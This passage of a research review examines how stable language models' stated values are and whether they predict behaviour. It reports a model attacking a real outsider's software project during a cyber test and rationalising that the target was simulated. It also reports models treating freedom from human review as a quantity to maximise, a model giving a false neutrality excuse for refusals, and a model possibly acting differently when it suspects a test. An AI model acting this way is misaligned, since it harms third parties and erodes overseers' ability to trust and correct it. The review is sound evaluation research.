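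The models' written reasoning suggests that the trend comes from newer models giving less weight to the scenario, rather than from better arithmetic. Two judge models classified the explanations that older and newer models from seven families gave for 13,538 choices against the expected value. Most of the older models had worked out the expected value and then let something in the scenario outweigh it. Among choices that followed the expected value, the share of explanations that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its choice.

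One scenario shows why the source of the stability matters. A model must choose between a framework that lets it make 34 of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble on one that allows either 80 or 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 80 and 10 to get 45 and took the gamble. Claude Opus 5 turned it down even when the sure option allowed only 14 unreviewed decisions, explaining that oversight catches errors it might not notice. Ranking the models only by their spreads in the token test would put the first two above Opus 5, but would not show that they had treated freedom from review as a quantity to maximise.

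### Habits of answering

A cruder source of false stability is a preference for options in one position. A model that always picks the first option will give the same answer however the question is paraphrased, as long as the options stay in the same order. In *PerSo* (2026), fifteen models chose between two persuaders shown in random order. Twelve picked the first 45% to 58% of the time, while the other three picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. An even split doesn't rule out a position preference, since a model could favour the first position on some questions and the second on others.

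Rotating the options stops this habit from favouring one answer overall but does not remove it. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas with ten possible answers, each reflecting a different group of cultures, and rotated the answers through all ten positions. Of the times models chose the Confucian Asian answer, 15.6% came when it was listed first, compared with the 10% expected if position had no effect. The paper calls this effect negligible, which is reasonable for a comparison of cultures, but any single choice may still depend on the order of the options.

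Yes-or-no questions are harder to interpret, because each answer combines a position, a word and a verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the three in 1.35 million trials with ten models and twenty dilemmas. Each dilemma sets a harmful act that serves the greater good against following a moral rule. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses the harmful act when "yes" endorses it ("Do you approve?"), and $p_-$ the probability when "no" does ("Do you oppose?"). Then

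$$z=p_++p_--1,\qquad b=p_+-p_-$$

where $z$ estimates the model's stance and $b$ the pull of the answer form. A model that says "yes" to everything has $p_+=1$ and $p_-=0$, so its stance is 0 and its bias is 1. A model that endorses the act under both questions has a stance of 1 and no bias.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an average bias of −0.91, so it mostly answered "no" whichever way the question was worded. A bias against the word "yes" accounted for −0.70 of this, and position for the rest. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased at −0.08. But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it leaned by 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question, approving when asked if it approved and opposing when asked if it opposed. A test that only reversed the question would have missed this tendency, possibly because a bias against the word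 "yes" offset it.

A strong preference can hide the same bias, much as a large margin can hide the effect of a steering vector. Huang estimates a model's stance $\theta$ separately, from how acceptable it rates each course of action, on a scale from −1 to 1. If $f$ is the pull of the question's form and $w$ is how gradually the model's choices change as its stance shifts, then

$$p_{\pm}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm f)/w}}$$

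If $f=0.3$ and $w=0.1$, a model with a strong stance of 0.8 endorses the act at least 99% of the time under both questions. A model with a weak stance of 0.1 endorses it 98% of the time under one question and 12% under the other. The wording has an equally strong pull in both cases, but the endorsement rates would reveal it only when the stance is weak.

### Refusals and revisions that change little

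A model that refuses every question has a flip rate of zero. Claude Opus 5.5 came close to this on part of the risk test. It refused every call in which it had to choose for itself, even though the tokens stood for nothing. Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 calls. A safety filter returned the refusals without giving a reason, so they may not reflect a choice by the model.

Other refusals depended on the order of the options. In the scenario about unreviewed decisions, Mikaelson and colleagues found that one model refused on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the sure option came first. Counting these refusals as choices would make the model look very unstable. If they were dropped, about 90% of the remaining answers would come from calls with the sure option first, so any position bias would no longer cancel out. The researchers excluded the model from their main analysis.

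Repetition can also look like stability. When steering made Llama 3.1 8B repeat the same phrases, its value scores hardly changed. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) gives a subtler example, in which six models rewrote their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tried it out in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. Across 54 runs, every model usually included clarity, curiosity and honesty among its stated values. GPT-4o kept this vocabulary through a run of 101 revisions, which made its values look firm.

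However, the revisions may have put little pressure on them. In one, GPT-4o kept all eight sections of the prompt, replaced words such as "Innovative" with "Pioneering", and described the result as a remarkable evolution. Stroganov sampled twenty of its revisions and, for each one, generated answers to the same question with the old and new prompts. A blind judge picked the better answer, then picked again with the order swapped. Its choice changed in all twenty comparisons, so it could not reliably tell the versions apart.

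The judge was GPT-4o itself, and the result reflects the judge as much as the revisions. If GPT-4o had found the answers equally good and chosen at random, its two verdicts on a pair would have agreed about half the time, and all twenty pairs would have conflicted only about once in a million tries. The judge must have strongly preferred one position, which could have masked modest differences in quality. Comparing neighbouring versions would also miss a change that built up slowly over a hundred revisions.

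In 22 of the 54 runs, words for at least one of four core values appeared in one prompt but were missing from a later one. Asking the models about their values without the rewriting loop gives better evidence that the stated values are their own. For each of the five models still available, the values in its final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's. This suggests that the models describe themselves in a stable way, but it doesn't show how much pressure their values would withstand.

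### How often people change their own answers

Instability is also easy to overinterpret, because people change their answers to hard moral questions too. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies that asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger study, participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared twice in every session, mixed in with others, and the order of the patients and their features varied. A participant's stability on a case is the share of their choices that went to the patient they chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%. Someone who decided by coin toss all twenty times would average about 59%.

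| Type of case | Average stability | Spread between people (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial cases | 99.0–99.6% | 2–4 points |
| Three controversial cases | 85.8–87.9% | 14–15 points |

On the controversial cases, individual participants' stability ranged from 50% to 100%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis were perfectly stable on all six cases. Given these averages and spreads, two answers from the same person to a controversial case would disagree about 17–20% of the time, compared with around 1% for an uncontroversial case.

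People wavered most when the choice was close for them. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to features such as years of life gained, then scored both patients using those weights. On the controversial cases, stability was higher when the scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. The margin calculation predicts the same pattern for models. Participants also took longer over choices that went against their usual answer, which suggests that carelessness was not the main cause. Their wavering does not show that they had no values, since the same people were almost perfectly consistent when one patient had a clearly better claim.

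The human figures are an imperfect baseline for models. People may recognise a case and repeat their earlier answer, which a model in a new chat cannot do. Thirty of the 82 recruits were also excluded because they answered too few questions, and those who remained may have been unusually careful.

The measuring method can make values look less stable than they are. Boerstler and colleagues trained a statistical model on each session and checked whether models from different sessions predicted the same choices for the same person. On average, the models made the same prediction in 79.6% of possible cases. But the figure was only 88.6% for imaginary participants who followed one fixed rule without error. More than half of the apparent disagreement would have arisen even if people were perfectly consistent.

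### Small changes that carry information

Some changes that a researcher considers irrelevant give the model a reason to choose differently. In one of the risk test's semantic variants, the model read that its tokens would convert into compute credits. In a later experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their tokens would earn them extra processors. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent fell by about half a token, and the researchers treated the shift as a response to higher stakes. Some of the model's instability under the semantic variants could therefore be a reasonable response to the content of the added sentences.

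The same problem affects the scenarios without a stated threshold. In some of them, such as one about agricultural policy, most of the instability came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximise a particular quantity. The original prompt had left open whether the model should maximise or be careful, so it would be strange to count the resulting change in its choice against its values.

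A change in context can also justify a different answer. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, accepted a sure payment about 1.8 tokens lower when choosing for a person than when choosing for itself. People are often more cautious with other people's money, and many would think they should be. A flip rate would count this caution as instability.

### Which priorities move under pressure

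In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models' priorities shift between contexts. They wrote scenarios that set pairs of opposing values against each other, such as power against universalism in a dispute over a river. A judge model rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each answer expressed a value, and the researchers compared each value's rating with the model's average. To apply pressure, they told the model that delay would cause systemic failure and that it had to pick one side immediately.

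| Value | Average change under pressure | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Security | +0.58 | 10 of 10 |
| Achievement | +0.39 | 9 of 10 |
| Conformity | +0.33 | 8 of 10 |
| Stimulation | −0.32 | 9 of 10 |
| Hedonism | −0.47 | 10 of 10 |
| Tradition | −0.54 | 9 of 10 |

The models may have shifted in similar ways because a warning of systemic failure is a reason to care more about security and less about pleasure, not because pressure overcame weakly held values. A sensible person might shift in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found similar shifts in one model at three levels of urgency, so the result doesn't depend on one exact wording. To separate the effect of urgency from the effect of the warning's content, they would need to test an equally urgent emergency that threatened something else, such as people's freedom.

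Another test asked the models to criticise each value, and a judge rated the answers from −2 for criticism to +2 for endorsement. Self-direction and universalism averaged 0.57 and 0.79, and neither fell below zero in any model. Security and benevolence stayed slightly positive on average, while the other six values scored below zero in all ten models. These scores reflect both where each value started and how far the request for criticism moved it. Power and conformity already scored slightly below zero when the researchers invited praise, so their negative scores under criticism don't show that they were easy to move.

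The two tests also give different results about which values are stable. Models defended self-direction against criticism but gave it lower priority under pressure. They gave achievement higher priority under pressure but did not maintain it when it was criticized. Assigning a model a stakeholder's role in the prompt shifted its priorities in the expected direction in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, but like other persona effects, this may show only that models follow instructions.

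### Controls that separate these cases

A single flip rate can't distinguish a firm preference from a habit, or a near-tie from a sensible response to new information. Testing the same dilemma with several controls can separate these explanations, because each would produce a different pattern of choices.

| What produces the answer | Options swapped | Irrelevant detail changed | Relevant detail changed |
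|---|---|---|---|
| A firm preference that responds to reasons | Same option | Same option | Moves the expected way if the change is large enough |
| A habit of picking the first position | Other option | No change | No change |
| Blanket refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| A comparison of expected values | Same option | Same option | Moves only if the numbers change |
| A near-tie | Often changes | Often changes | Usually moves the expected way |

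Option swaps are already common. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), for example, asks which of two wrongs is worse and shows each pair in both orders. But the average over both orders is the same for a model that always picks the first position and one that is undecided, since both choose each option half the time. Researchers should also report how often the model picks the same option in both orders, and count refusals separately for each order. For yes-or-no questions, they need to reverse the question and try neutral labels as well. Alternatively, they can let the model answer freely and have another model classify the decision. When Huang did this, judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and the stances closely matched those from the separate ratings.

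Researchers should pair a relevant change with an irrelevant one of similar length, as in the clinical study that compared reversed values with reworded ones, and predict beforehand which way the relevant change will shift the model's choices. The risk test already includes a relevant change, since the sure payment rises from 5 to 15 tokens. A model that always picks the first option, or always takes the sure payment, never switches at the right point. To detect a model that only compares expected values, researchers need a relevant change that doesn't alter the numbers, such as a different beneficiary. GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent stayed at 9.5 tokens whether it chose for itself, a person or another AI, and whether or not the tokens stood for money or processors. Pure calculation would produce this result, but risk neutrality is also a defensible attitude when the stakes are so small.

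A model's inconsistency is easier to judge when compared with how often people change their answers to a repeated question. If a model's answers to the controversial kidney cases differed between runs 15% of the time, it would be slightly more consistent than the people in Boerstler and colleagues' study. The same rate on the uncontroversial cases would be more than ten times the human rate and much harder to excuse. A fair comparison needs to give people and the model the same cases in the same format, with the repeats mixed in among other questions so that people are less likely to answer from memory.

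## Whether stable answers predict what a model does

People who hold an attitude strongly tend to act on it. If a language model's stable answers come from firmly held values, those answers should help predict the advice it gives, the arguments in its longer answers and its actions when it works on its own. Most stability tests record only the model's answers to the test questions, so researchers have to measure its behavior separately and compare the two.

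### From preferences to advice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has run the most direct test of this link. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five leading models' preferences among 72 potential donation recipients. For every pair, they asked each model five times which recipient had the more positive impact on the world, then ranked the recipients from its choices. They also asked each model to rank 36 recipients in a single answer. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model, so the preferences depended little on the question format.

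In separate chats, one simulated user who had won $1,000 in the lottery asked which of two recipients to donate to, and another asked how to divide $100,000 among the 36 recipients. To measure refusals, the researchers repeated each two-way request until the model gave a valid answer, up to a hundred times. Nobody told the models to act on their preferences. The table shows how closely each result followed the preferences from the pairwise test. A positive figure for refusals means the model refused more often when it ranked the recipients lower.

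| Model | Single ranking | Advice on two recipients | Division of $100,000 | Refusals to advise | Accuracy on a reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| E | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.10 |

The figures for advice are extremely high, but the advice question nearly paraphrased the preference question. Someone who has just said which of two recipients does more good will usually recommend that one, and the instructions for dividing $100,000 were to give more money to the more useful recipients. In every model, advice about two recipients matched the pairwise preferences more closely than the model's own single ranking did. The result still shows that a preference measured in one chat reappears in another, where it could affect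 a user's decision.

The refusals are better evidence of an effect on behaviour, because they aren't answers to a question about impact. They also show that the reason a model gave didn't match what it did. Model B said in about nine out of ten refusals that it had to stay neutral, whichever recipients were involved, yet it refused more often when it ranked the recipients lower. A neutral adviser would have refused equally often regardless of rank. A model may have good reason to hesitate between two recipients it considers ineffective, but neutrality is then the wrong explanation.

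### Preferences that barely affect the work

Slama and colleagues tested whether models work harder when a recipient they prefer would benefit. They had a user ask for help with true-or-false questions about short passages and promise to donate the prize to a named recipient. Models B and C were more accurate when they preferred the recipient. Model D tended to be less accurate when it preferred the recipient, but this pattern was significant only on a second set of questions. Models A and E showed no clear relationship between preference and accuracy.

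Even in model C, the effect was tiny. The model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The correlation of 0.64 reflects how regularly accuracy rose with preference across recipients, not how much it rose. The stability of the preferences also did not predict which models would behave this way, since all five were almost equally consistent.

The researchers then gave the models 53 general assistant tasks and 16 cybersecurity puzzles, which were longer and required tools. They compared each model's performance for its five most preferred recipients with its performance for its five least preferred and found no significant difference. But if a model solves 80% of the tasks and the runs are independent, this experiment would reliably detect only gaps of at least about 4 percentage points on the assistant tasks and 8 on the puzzles. It would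 probably have missed an effect as small as model C's.

This result doesn't clearly count against firm preferences, because nobody tried to change the models' rankings. The user had also already chosen the recipient, and a librarian who admires one charity and distrusts another may help supporters of both equally well because she cares more about treating readers fairly. The result does count against the preferences by the psychologists' stricter standard, which also requires an influence on behaviour, but a stronger attitude can override even a strong one.

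Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training may have made models so intent on being helpful that other preferences hardly affect their work. Or the preferences may be associations learned from text, which produce consistent rankings but don't motivate the model to do anything. The wording of the preference question makes the second explanation more plausible. Models were asked which recipient does more good, and a model can hold a stable belief about that without wanting the money to go to that recipient.

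Which explanation is right matters for safety, because if helpfulness is keeping the preferences from affecting the model's choices, they could have more influence in ambiguous situations or in models with weaker helpfulness training. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving the model a choice that doesn't require it to be unhelpful. For example, it might have time to finish only one of two equally urgent tasks that benefit different recipients. A model with any motive to favour one recipient should choose the task that benefits that recipient. The researcher could then make that task progressively less urgent and see when the model switches to the other, which would also measure the firmness of the preference.

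### Short answers and long ones

Most answers users receive are also longer than a one-word recommendation. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values behind short and long answers in five small open models. For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to make her health status public. Disclosure supports values such as honesty and courage, while silence supports privacy and independence. The researchers treated each list of values as a team and the chosen action as the winning side. They then estimated the weight of 301 values with an algorithm designed to rank players in online games.

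For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those that reflected the values they preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier ranked higher. These rankings correlated only weakly with the ones from short answers. Turning the models into assistants modestly improved the match. The rankings also depended on the number of arguments, as those from 10 and 20 arguments were more consistent with each other than with those from 5.

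Some of the mismatch must come from measurement error, which lowers a correlation more when both rankings contain it. Two rankings with reliabilities of $r_1$ and $r_2$ can correlate at no more than $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$, so if both reliabilities were 0.5, the limit would be 0.5 even if the rankings reflected exactly the same values. Nair and Wang generated ten long answers to each dilemma at a temperature of 0.9, and one model, OLMo, answered so inconsistently that they consider this a possible reason its long answers matched its short ones poorly. The short rankings probably contain plenty of error too, because they estimate 301 values from 1,360 choices.

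The order of arguments is also an imperfect sign of priority, because a writer may open with the point readers will accept most easily, even when told to start with the most important one. Still, these models' one-word choices do little to predict which values they will emphasise in an essay. Röttger and colleagues similarly found that many of the models' political answers reversed when the format changed from multiple choice to blog posts.

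### Two stable measures that disagree

Measurement error is a less convincing explanation for the mismatch that Huang, Qin and colleagues report in *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026). In a questionnaire, ten models rated how well each of 40 short descriptions fitted them, which gave scores for ten basic values. The models also answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 online posts, mostly from people seeking advice. Each question offered four actions, each written to express a different value.

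Both measures were stable. Across five wordings of the instructions, the questionnaire scores typically varied by 9.3% of their average, and the share of choices that went to each value varied by 2.5%. Scores on the English and Chinese versions of the questionnaire correlated at 0.95 or higher in every model. Temperature had no significant effect on how often the models chose each value in the four models tested at several temperatures. Yet the questionnaire scores and the choices correlated at only 0.32. Among 47 people who took both tests, the correlation was 0.41.

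The third view predicts this, since each measurement repeats well but they can't both be good measures of the same values. But the correlation compares only ten values, so a figure of 0.32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.8. Testing ten models does little to narrow that range, because the models all chose any given value at nearly the same rate, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair of models.

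Such close agreement may mean that the choices depended on how good the advice in each option was. In one example, a parent is upset that their former partner plans to introduce their three-year-old son to a new girlfriend without discussing it first. One option is to insist on being consulted about all future plans, and another is to propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed. Many advisers would recommend the meeting whether they valued power or benevolence more. Two language models wrote all the options, so the options for some values may generally have been better advice than those for others. The average human choices matched the models' at 0.99, as they would if people and models recognised the same good advice.

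The stability checks on the choices also have a weakness, because they compare totals over thousands of questions, in which opposite flips cancel out. Despite the paper's title, in both tests the models chose actions for strangers in a questionnaire rather than acting themselves.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing behavior by comparing models' answers to standard preference questions with their moves in strategic games. Every model appeared to give environmental outcomes a lot of weight in its answers but much less in its moves. The models also appeared to give less weight to their partner's payoff in the games. Moves in a game can depend on predictions about what the partner will do, which might explain some of the difference. Even so, predictions based on the answers would have overestimated how generously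 the models played.

### Conduct that stayed the same when it should have changed

A security incident during AISI's testing revealed a much more serious gap between answers and actions. In July 2026 the institute tested how well Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could solve a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

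Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation. During long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, inserting as many as sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue its task in some copies, and in others asked it directly about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

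After about four additions of evidence, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all sixteen additions. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked under conditions in which they answered that this would harm real people.

A self-referential metric would give Mythos 5's conduct a perfect score, because sixteen changes to the prompt produced no flips. But each change added a strong moral reason to stop, so the same result means the model's conduct failed to respond to any of them. Testing only the model's answers would have been just as misleading, because the answers did change in the right direction. GYROval also found a gap between advising and acting, but Järviniemi and colleagues kept the situation the same for both.

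When the researchers also added a section that told the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Its conduct was therefore fairly easy to change with an explicit instruction, though not with the sixteen facts that gave evidence of harm. This makes it too simple to explain the attacks by saying that the model firmly put its task above other people's safety. Järviniemi and colleagues still consider the three remaining attacks concerning.

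Inattention may explain part of the gap. A direct question makes the model consider the maintainer's interests, but during a long task it may not think about them at all. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A researcher could test this by asking the question first and then letting the same copy resume its task. If inattention is the cause, the attacks should become much rarer.

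Mythos 5 also often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, on grounds the researchers judged invalid. For example, it treated signs that the project used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human developers use such tools. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. If so, its beliefs adapt to its behavior instead of guiding it.

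The size of the gap depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models. Claude Opus 5.5, the exception among the seven, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test. Not attacking in the replay is therefore weaker evidence of how it would act in ordinary use.

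### Values in real conversations

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying conversations people have for their own purposes. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave one of three Claude models a subjective task in one of twenty languages. A Claude model recorded which of 339 values appeared in each conversation's responses. The researchers reduced these labels to four axes, including deference versus caution and warmth versus rigour. They adjusted the results for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

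On average, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this 0.38 gap means that a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. Each average covers roughly 100,000 conversations, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it predicts single replies poorly.

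The models' answers also varied by language, leaning most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic points out that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of how good it is. The company doesn't know how much of this variation is desirable, because languages have different conversational norms. Anyone who counts translation as an irrelevant change in a perturbation test is assuming that none of it is.

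The values that Claude emphasised also differed between English and Chinese, whereas Huang and colleagues found nearly identical questionnaire profiles in these two languages. The results are compatible because they come from different models and measure different things. Warmth and brevity are closer to manner than to moral priorities, and two profiles can correlate highly despite small differences. But a model that gives the same questionnaire results in two languages may still treat users of those languages differently.

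Researchers who observe real use can learn which situations arise, how often, and what pressure users apply, which they can't learn from dilemmas written for a test. *Values in the Wild* (2025), the earlier study that supplied the list of values, found that models strongly resisted users in 3.0% of conversations, typically when the task was likely to violate Anthropic's usage policy. Models may also behave more naturally when nothing in the conversation resembles a test.

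However, observation can't show what the model would have done if one detail had been different. Statistical adjustment removes only recorded differences, and Hindi and Russian speakers may write about their business plans differently in ways the labels miss. The labels may also be biased, because the model that assigned them could mistake ordinary politeness in one language for warmth. They also don't show whether the model came close to choosing differently. Together, the four axes account for only 15% of the variation in the values expressed.

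A sample of conversations can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, there is about a 73% chance that a sample of 309,815 conversations will contain no example. A perturbation test can recreate the situation as often as needed and change one fact at a time, as Järviniemi and colleagues did after the incident.

Researchers can combine the two methods when users agree to share their conversations, as Ding and colleagues did with donated coding sessions. A researcher could do the same with the business plan by translating a Hindi speaker's request into Russian and changing nothing else. If only the tone of the reply changed, the model would be adapting its manner to the language, but it would be much harder to defend recommending the investment in one language and advising against it in the other.
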